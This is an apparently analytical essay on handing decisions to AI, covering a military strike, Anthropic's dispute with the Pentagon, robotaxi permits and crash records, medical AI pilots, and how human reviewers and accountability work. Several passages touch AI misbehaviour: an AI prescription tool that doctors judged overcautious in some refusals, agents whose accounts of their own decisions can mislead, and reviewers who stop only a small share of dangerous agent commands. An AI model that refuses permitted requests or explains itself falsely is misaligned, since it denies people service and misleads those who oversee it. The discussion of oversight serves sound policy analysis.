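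The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first report in April, and the command has held it since. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. As of early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented after such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded an unclassified account.

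This delay mattered for more than blame, because other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, perhaps from the same faulty records. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

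### What Anthropic refused

The day before the war began, the US government broke with Anthropic, whose model Claude was helping to run Maven. Anthropic had barred two military uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use.

Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He supported most military uses of AI. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, even if the AI works perfectly.

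Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that existing law and policy already set the limits. They argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it didn't, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out where needed. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

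Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained limits similar to Anthropic's. But the clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon could therefore weaken OpenAI's limit by changing its own policy, whereas Anthropic's would have held despite such a change.

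Anthropic sued, and two courts issued different interim rulings. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation, which she considered likely retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, issued under another law. While the cases continued, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

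The Pentagon is right that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and it would be strange if a company's terms of service settled the matter. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Punishing a supplier for refusing a contract term is much harder to justify, and it discourages other companies from saying that their product isn't ready. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on Minab, because both allowed Claude to help people choose targets.

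### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear command is the one area where the US and China have written down a shared position. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and covers only that decision. An AI could still analyse radar data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a response to a president with only minutes to decide.

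In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov doubted the warning partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. A human in charge of nuclear weapons offers much less protection if software has already filtered out the details that might make them doubt a warning.

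Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

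If Bessent's account is accurate, the new promise covers far more than the 2024 statement but is much easier to disown. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since a person who approved a list of a thousand targets without opening any of the files would have been involved in every strike. The governments have at least announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which could help if an autonomous weapon attacked something by mistake.

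### Arguments over autonomous weapons

The best argument for autonomy is speed. A ship under attack from twenty missiles can't wait for a sailor to approve twenty shots. Few people object to letting its guns fire by themselves, and the American directive exempts such guns from senior review. But this argument applies only to defence against fast-moving objects. An army attacking a building that has stood for decades usually has time to check what is inside, and there was time to check in Minab.

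Supporters also point out that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. How much autonomy this justifies depends on whether the operator has already chosen a target. If she has chosen a tank and the drone loses contact on its final approach, it can finish the attack and still count as semi-autonomous. If it loses contact before she has chosen anything, the army can have it return home or let it find its own target. Returning wastes a flight, and a side that loses most of its flights this way may lose the battle. That is a real military disadvantage, but a drone that finds its own target may still mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a school bus, for a military one.

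Machines' ability to recognise targets is changing quickly. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven identified under 30 percent. AI has improved a great deal since, so it can probably do better now. Camouflage remains a problem, though. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting would find less than half of the targets because the enemy hides them.

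Software that makes fewer mistakes than human analysts could still kill more civilians if it leads to more strikes. Suppose analysts plan 100 strikes a day and choose the wrong building in 2 percent of them. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, mistaken strikes rise from 2 to 10 a day. The total over the whole war could still fall if the faster pace shortens it, but advocates need to show that this happens. The war in Iran hasn't supported their case, since it was still going on in late November, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

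The hardest argument to answer for fully autonomous weapons is that an enemy may deploy them first. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need them to defend themselves in that case. This is consistent with his refusal in February, which he based on the models' reliability at the time. But he would still need a way to tell when the models had become reliable enough, and an army that is losing to autonomous weapons is unlikely to wait for test results before deploying its own.

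Opponents reply that each side's fear of falling behind gives the other a reason to hurry, so both could end up with weapons that neither trusts. A treaty could break that cycle if governments could verify it, but that is difficult because a software update can let a drone that used to ask for approval attack without it, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. Governments could more easily verify a ban on weapons built only to hunt people, or they could require armies to record who approved each strike. Those records would at least help investigators after a suspicious attack, but only if the army handed them over.

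## Removing the human in stages in cars and medicine

Armies seldom publish how often they hit the wrong target, so outsiders can't tell when a weapon has become reliable enough to need less supervision. Cars and medical tests are easier to judge because a robotaxi company in the US must report its crashes to the federal government, and a breast-screening programme eventually learns about most of the cancers it missed. Regulators and health services have used figures like these to take people out of narrow tasks one stage at a time, though in one well-known case a regulator required a human driver again.

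### California's permits

In California, a company has to test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can run a driverless service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each stage. The DMV tightened the rules in April 2026 (Mishra, 2026), and they now include minimum mileages.

| Stage | Who is in the car | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
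| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver who can take over | Proof that it could pay $5 million in damages |
| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a link to remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Commercial service | Passengers only | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe enough. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, according to Automotive Fleet. To charge passengers for driverless rides, a company also needs a permit from another agency, the California Public Utilities Commission.

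The mileage minimum is a weak test. Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo runs its robotaxis, by the company's estimate. A driverless car ten times as dangerous would average 1.9 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, and would have about a 15 percent chance of finishing the stage without any. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which must address "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term. The DMV can also revoke a permit if it finds such a risk later. This gives officials a lot of discretion, but they would struggle to write a precise threshold for a technology that can fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

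### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won approval in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, but a human driver who had just seen someone go under the front of the car would almost certainly have stayed where they were.

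On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise had hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

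Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so in effect the DMV sent it back to the first stage. The company soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash. Unlike the case of one bad driver, every other Cruise car on the road had the same fault during that time. A regulator can withdraw a permit quickly only if it learns about failures quickly, and the DMV could have acted sooner if it had seen the complete footage, which it depended on Cruise to provide.

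### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has by far the longest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they have with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are derived from its published figures.

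| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With an injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With an injury, where one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts include every crash, regardless of fault. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, even if it drives carefully.

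Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But the raw data are public, and its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent paper, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles.

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figures for human drivers, because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

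A tougher objection is that the average driver is too easy a standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. It also can't compare its cars with taxi drivers, the people they are most likely to replace. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, checked whether that explained the difference by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models, and 92 percent fewer than drivers overall, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

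The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. The serious-injury result rests on only three crashes, so given chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The result also excludes crashes for which Waymo can't obtain the police report in time. Even an 85 percent reduction would make the cars much safer than human drivers on those streets.

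Crash figures also miss dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### What remote staff control

No one sits in a Waymo car ready to take over, but people still help it remotely. California DMV regulations distinguish remote drivers, who steer and brake the vehicle, from remote assistants, who give it information or advice, and set training and qualification requirements for both.

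Waymo's cars rely on human assistants for help with unusual situations, such as a road that construction workers have half closed. A car can send an assistant its camera views and a question, and the assistant might tell it which lane is open or suggest a path. The car steers and brakes itself throughout, and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is too few to watch each car drive.

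Remote assistance doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. Humans are out of the loop for nearly all of the journey, but someone is briefly in the loop when a car stops and waits for an answer. Because the car's software triggers the requests, assistants help only with problems that it detects. Cruise also had remote staff, but its software mistook a woman under the car for a side impact, so it had no basis for requesting help for her.

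Assistants can also become a bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first send an assistant a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came slowly, and stopped cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service. Stopping is usually safe when a single car can't resolve a situation, but hundreds of stopped cars can block fire engines.

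Waymo's safety record therefore covers the cars and assistants together. We can't infer from it how safe the software would be if nobody answered the cars' requests for help.

### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, R, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is approximately

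e^(−Rn).

A fleet that drives far enough without a death makes this chance small, and a rate as high as R becomes hard to believe. For 95 percent confidence, the chance has to fall to 5 percent:

n = −ln(0.05) / R = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years just to show that they were no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

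Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but it can't use the simplest version of the test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one belongs in the total. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

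Less severe crashes give an answer much sooner because they are more common. The same formula gives these distances:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The injury-crash rates come from Waymo's cities and the death rate is RAND's national one, so the table shows only rough proportions. It also can't show that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. They probably do, since injuries and deaths often both result from speeding, alcohol or inattention, and alcohol doesn't impair Waymo's software. But software might avoid thousands of ordinary crashes and still kill people through a rare fault that human drivers don't have.

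Software updates make the counting harder. At, say, 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need almost 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and it will have changed the software long before then. If the count restarted with each update, no version would reach 275 million. But if miles driven on older versions still count, the average can hide a bad update. For example, if Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 250 million miles and 1.5, two and a half times as many, over the last 21 million, the average would be 0.67, the figure Waymo reports.

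Waymo pools crash data from all its versions because splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics. It evaluates each new version before release using simulation and other tests. But it already drives enough to publish injury-crash results for the latest few months alongside the total. Those recent results would be a better guide to the cars now on the road.

### An eye test without a doctor

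In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, the first medical system to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

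Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience, so the trial closely resembled normal use. Specialists at a separate reading centre judged the same eyes using better photographs and a scan of the retina.

The main analysis covered 819 people. Of the 198 with more than mild disease, the software caught 173, or 87 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, or 90 percent. Both figures beat the targets the researchers set before the trial. The software couldn't get a usable image for about 4 percent of participants, and patients in that situation still need a specialist.

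The trial didn't compare the software with doctors doing the same job, so it doesn't show that the software is better than a specialist. But many people with diabetes never get their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative is often no test. The software's errors are also fairly easy to recover from. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year. IDx accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance, so the family doctor didn't have to answer for a judgment she hadn't made.

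### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. It did so under a state programme that can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, sets out the terms.

A patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and allergies, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers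 most of them low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The list includes vitamin E, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

Under the agreement, the doctors' role shrinks in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
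- From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In all three phases, the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor.

After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Medical Economics (2026) put the first threshold at 250 reviews for each class of drug, which might help explain the slow progress. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91 percent of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28 percent of requests, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31 percent of those.

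Out of 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor supported. In the last phase, most of those 22 would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The state's *Healthcare AI* slides report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

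The phases are also short for a test of rare harm. RAND's formula applies to patients as well as miles. If none of 250 patients has a serious injury, we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below 1.2 percent. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.24 percent, which would still allow 240 serious injuries a year at 100,000 renewals a year. Later sampling could also miss the problem. If ten of 10,000 renewals were dangerous, a 5 percent sample would have a 60 percent chance of including none of them.

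Doctors also make mistakes with renewals, often approving them without speaking to the patient, and patients can be harmed if they run out of medicine. The pilot can't yet show whether it does better. Agreement with doctors is a reasonable first measure, but it doesn't show how patients' health is affected. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases.

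It is less clear who would pay if a renewal hurt someone. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and preserves patients' right to sue. It also protects the doctors named on the prescriptions from professional discipline by the state if all they did was rely on the AI. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that the company's terms of use disclaimed liability. The state has since asked for clearer terms. Mello says the courts haven't settled the question because hardly anyone has brought a case.

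The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it heard about the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase but doesn't address the later ones, which are the purpose of the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to push for physician oversight. It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs federal permission. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for it, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

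Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah had also approved pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Mello had warned about this kind of growth, in which approval for one modest use soon leads to many others. The original pilot had produced only preliminary results by then, so its success can't have been the reason for the expansion.

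### One radiologist instead of two

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of that work. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readings or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

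Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group but found more cancers, 338 compared with 262. The rate of false alarms was only slightly higher in the AI group, at 1.5 percent compared with 1.4 percent.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good. The better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, since screening missed many of those tumours. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse, and they did.

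Of all these examples, this trial is the strongest evidence for removing a person, because it assigned the AI at random and the researchers waited to see who became ill. It supports removing one radiologist for most women. It can't show what the remaining radiologist adds, because it had no group in which the software worked alone. Besides replacing one reader, the software pointed out suspicious areas to the other, which may explain some of the extra cancers detected.

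### What made these handovers possible

Each of these systems does one narrow job. IDx-DR diagnoses only one eye disease, and Waymo launches its service city by city. A narrow job produces many similar cases, so people can measure a meaningful error rate. A general assistant that books flights and edits contracts would have no single error rate to compare with a person's.

The measurements vary a lot in quality. MASAI counted cancers and Waymo counts injuries, while Utah has mostly counted how often doctors agree with the software. Utah would lose that measure if it removed the doctors, so it needs to start tracking patients' health before the last phase begins.

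All of them can also return a difficult case to a person, but how well that works depends on how long the case can wait. A patient with a week of pills left can wait a day for a doctor. A car in the middle of a junction can't wait long for an assistant, and a car that is about to hit someone can't wait at all. Removing the driver therefore requires stronger evidence than removing the doctor who renews vitamin prescriptions.

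Finally, regulators can withdraw permission. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, and California sent Cruise back to testing with drivers. This works best while people are still doing most of the work. Losing Cruise's cars caused little disruption in San Francisco because the city still had plenty of human drivers. A screening programme that had halved its radiologists would find it much harder to go back to having two radiologists read each scan, especially if those who remained had lost some of their skill.

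## When one kind of decision can responsibly be handed over

Waymo's crash record and the Swedish breast-screening trial both suggest the rule that a job should go to a machine once it makes fewer mistakes than a person. Anyone who keeps the human after that point has to justify the extra mistakes. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, defends a version of this rule for governments. He finds no good basis for a right to a human decision, and thinks the state owes people a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses this view and argues that an agency with a flawed algorithm should fix it instead of adding a human who may be just as unreliable.

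Solove and Matsumi (2024) use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the common argument that decisions should be automated because people decide badly. People often do, but that alone doesn't justify replacing them. An agency also needs to know how many mistakes the machine makes, both alone and with a person checking it.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 refund claims and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A reviewer catches 14 percent of the errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, and wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

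0.02 × 0.86 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0172 + 0.0098 = 0.027.

The review raises the error rate from 2 percent to 2.7 percent. The reviewer fixes 28 of the AI's 200 errors but wrongly changes 98 correct decisions, because the AI makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one.

| Reviewer | AI errors that remain | New errors by the reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 14% | 172 | 98 | 270 |
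| Catches 49% | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| Catches 60% | 80 | 98 | 178 |

If the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only when

c × e > f × (1 − e).

In this example, the reviewer has to catch more than 49 percent of the errors to do more good than harm. If the AI were wrong 20 percent of the time, catching just over 4 percent would be enough. If it were wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would make matters worse. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

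The 1 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A reviewer who still caught only 14 percent of the errors but wrongly overturned just 0.1 percent of correct decisions would lower the error rate to about 1.8 percent. An employer therefore has to measure both rates to know whether its reviewers help.

People can also do more than veto. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites several studies in which agents that a person could steer outperformed fully autonomous ones. The person can supply preferences and context that the agent lacks, a benefit the formula leaves out. Agents have improved since those studies, which date from before February 2026, so the advantage may have shrunk for tasks with a clear right answer. It probably lasts longer for tasks where the right answer depends on what the user wants.

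### Rare errors and shared errors

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose each one costs the shop 100 dollars. Over 10,000 claims, mistakes cost 20,000 dollars without the reviewer and 27,000 with the reviewer. But suppose one of the AI's 200 errors is a payment of a million dollars to a thief. The reviewer has only a 14 percent chance of catching it, but that saves the shop 140,000 dollars on average, while the reviewer's effect on all the other claims costs about 7,000. Leaving wages aside, the review is now worth having, although the error rate is still 2.7 percent. The same is true whenever a single AI error in the 10,000 claims would cost more than about 50,000 dollars.

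Ordinary testing could easily miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 claims, so the shop would do better to limit how much it can lose on any one decision. If only 100 of the claims are large enough to cause a disaster, the reviewer can read those carefully and leave the other 9,900 to the AI. The reviewer would then overturn about one correct decision instead of 98.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. A hundred clerks who each get 2 percent of their cases wrong will mostly make different mistakes on different days. An AI with the same average could get every case right for 49 days and then, after a bad update, get every case wrong on the fiftieth. At 200 cases a day, an appeals office that could easily handle the clerks' average of four mistakes a day would have 200 to handle from that one day.

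Errors can also fall mostly on the same group of people. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave the right answers, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a lender's software could be right about 98 percent of applicants and wrong about every recent immigrant, if recent immigrants made up the other 2 percent. A reviewer who catches 14 percent of errors on average might catch none of these if they shared the software's blind spot.

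### The responsibility gap

Even a machine that passes every test will sometimes harm someone. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that when a machine learns during use, the harm may be nobody's fault. We normally blame people for what they can control. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after the sale, so neither can predict what it will do.

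One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The elevator isn't defective, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this one. Matthias adds that knowing 97 percent of elevators run close to their best doesn't settle who should answer for this delay.

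He also rejects having an expert check every decision. Software that diagnoses lung cancer is useful in rural areas because they have no experienced pathologist. If they had one to check every diagnosis, they wouldn't need the software.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver. By the time he crashes, he may be unable to control the car, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a hospital that installs diagnostic software can't predict which patients the software will fail, but knows it will fail some. The hospital chose the software, the patients to use it on, and the safeguards, which suggests that its responsibility for the failures traces back to those choices.

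This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A legislature can make the elevator's owner pay for any harm it causes, even if the owner was careful, and insurance can spread the cost. Criminal punishment usually requires knowledge or intent, so if everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to punish. That seems acceptable if we would have called the same harm an accident without AI. It is much less acceptable if an organisation chose the machine so that nobody would have to answer for its decisions, and adding a clerk to sign for the machine doesn't solve that problem.

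### Control without approving each decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define meaningful human control so that it doesn't require a person in the loop. They extend John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people control their own actions to cover people who act through machines.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must detect children when they are present, and only then. The wolf software fails this condition even when all its answers are right, because adding snow to an image would change them.

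Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. At the shop, an engineer might know that the refund agent misreads dark photographs but assume the finance director allows for this. The director might accept responsibility for refunds but believe the agent reads photographs perfectly. Together they have the necessary understanding, but neither has enough of it to be in control.

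On this account, a clerk who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. A commander might have it without approving each shot, if she understands a weapon's limits and uses it only where it can operate within them. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime might also have meaningful control, which makes the attack his act and lets a court punish him for it.

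It is harder to say how responsive a system has to be, or whose reasons it should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a threshold and will disagree about which values count. They think, for example, that a self-driving car should obey society's traffic rules rather than a driver's personal interpretation of them.

The tracing condition can be met even though nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its answers. It requires a person to understand the system's abilities and effects, much as a doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works. That understanding depends on good tests. Testers can change one feature at a time, for example by showing the software a husky in the snow or submitting the same refund claim under a different surname. If the system still can't cope with some situations, designers can keep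 it away from them, for example by giving self-driving cars a lane without cyclists.

### Decisions that citizens can't follow

A system could meet both conditions and still be impossible for the people it affects to understand. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that this makes public decisions less legitimate, even when they are accurate. Governments can force people to obey, so citizens must be able to take part in their decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on complex algorithms makes both harder. The problem would remain even if everyone had agreed to share their data, because consenting doesn't help people understand what the algorithm does with it.

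If a tax agency uses software to choose whom to audit, Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice. He doesn't think it is enough for the agency to explain that the software looks for likely tax evaders and publish its success rate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required less in the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. The court held that Loomis had no right to see how the software worked. It was enough that outside studies had checked its accuracy and that he could see his own answers and the result.

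Danaher accepts that algorithms have benefits, such as catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and he doubts that simply blocking them would be right. But he also doubts that human review would solve the problem. The reviewer may be unable to follow the software, and if only experts can follow it, citizens end up depending on the experts. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might lead people to defer to it. He notes that in chess teams of a human and a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often.

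Huq replies that human decisions are often opaque as well. Police officers stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court refuses to hear cases without giving any. It is fair to compare AI with officials as they are, including those who barely explain themselves. This reply has become stronger since 2016 because language models can patiently answer a citizen's questions. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents' accounts of themselves can mislead. A fluent but false explanation can be worse than none if it leads a citizen to waste an appeal on a factor that played no part in the decision.

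Being able to contest a decision probably matters more to most people than understanding the software. Robodebt's victims needed to know that it had averaged their income, which they could have been told without reading its code. They also needed an official who would look at their payslips and could cancel the debt. An agency that can't provide both the explanation and the official shouldn't automate the decision, however accurate the software is.

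### Judgments that one person owes another

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if they could understand it and appeal. JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* (2026) raises this question about software that helps courts decide on bail and sentences. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, worries about automated public services more generally. He described a possible slide "from citizen to consumer and then on to serf" in a lecture covered in UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services*.

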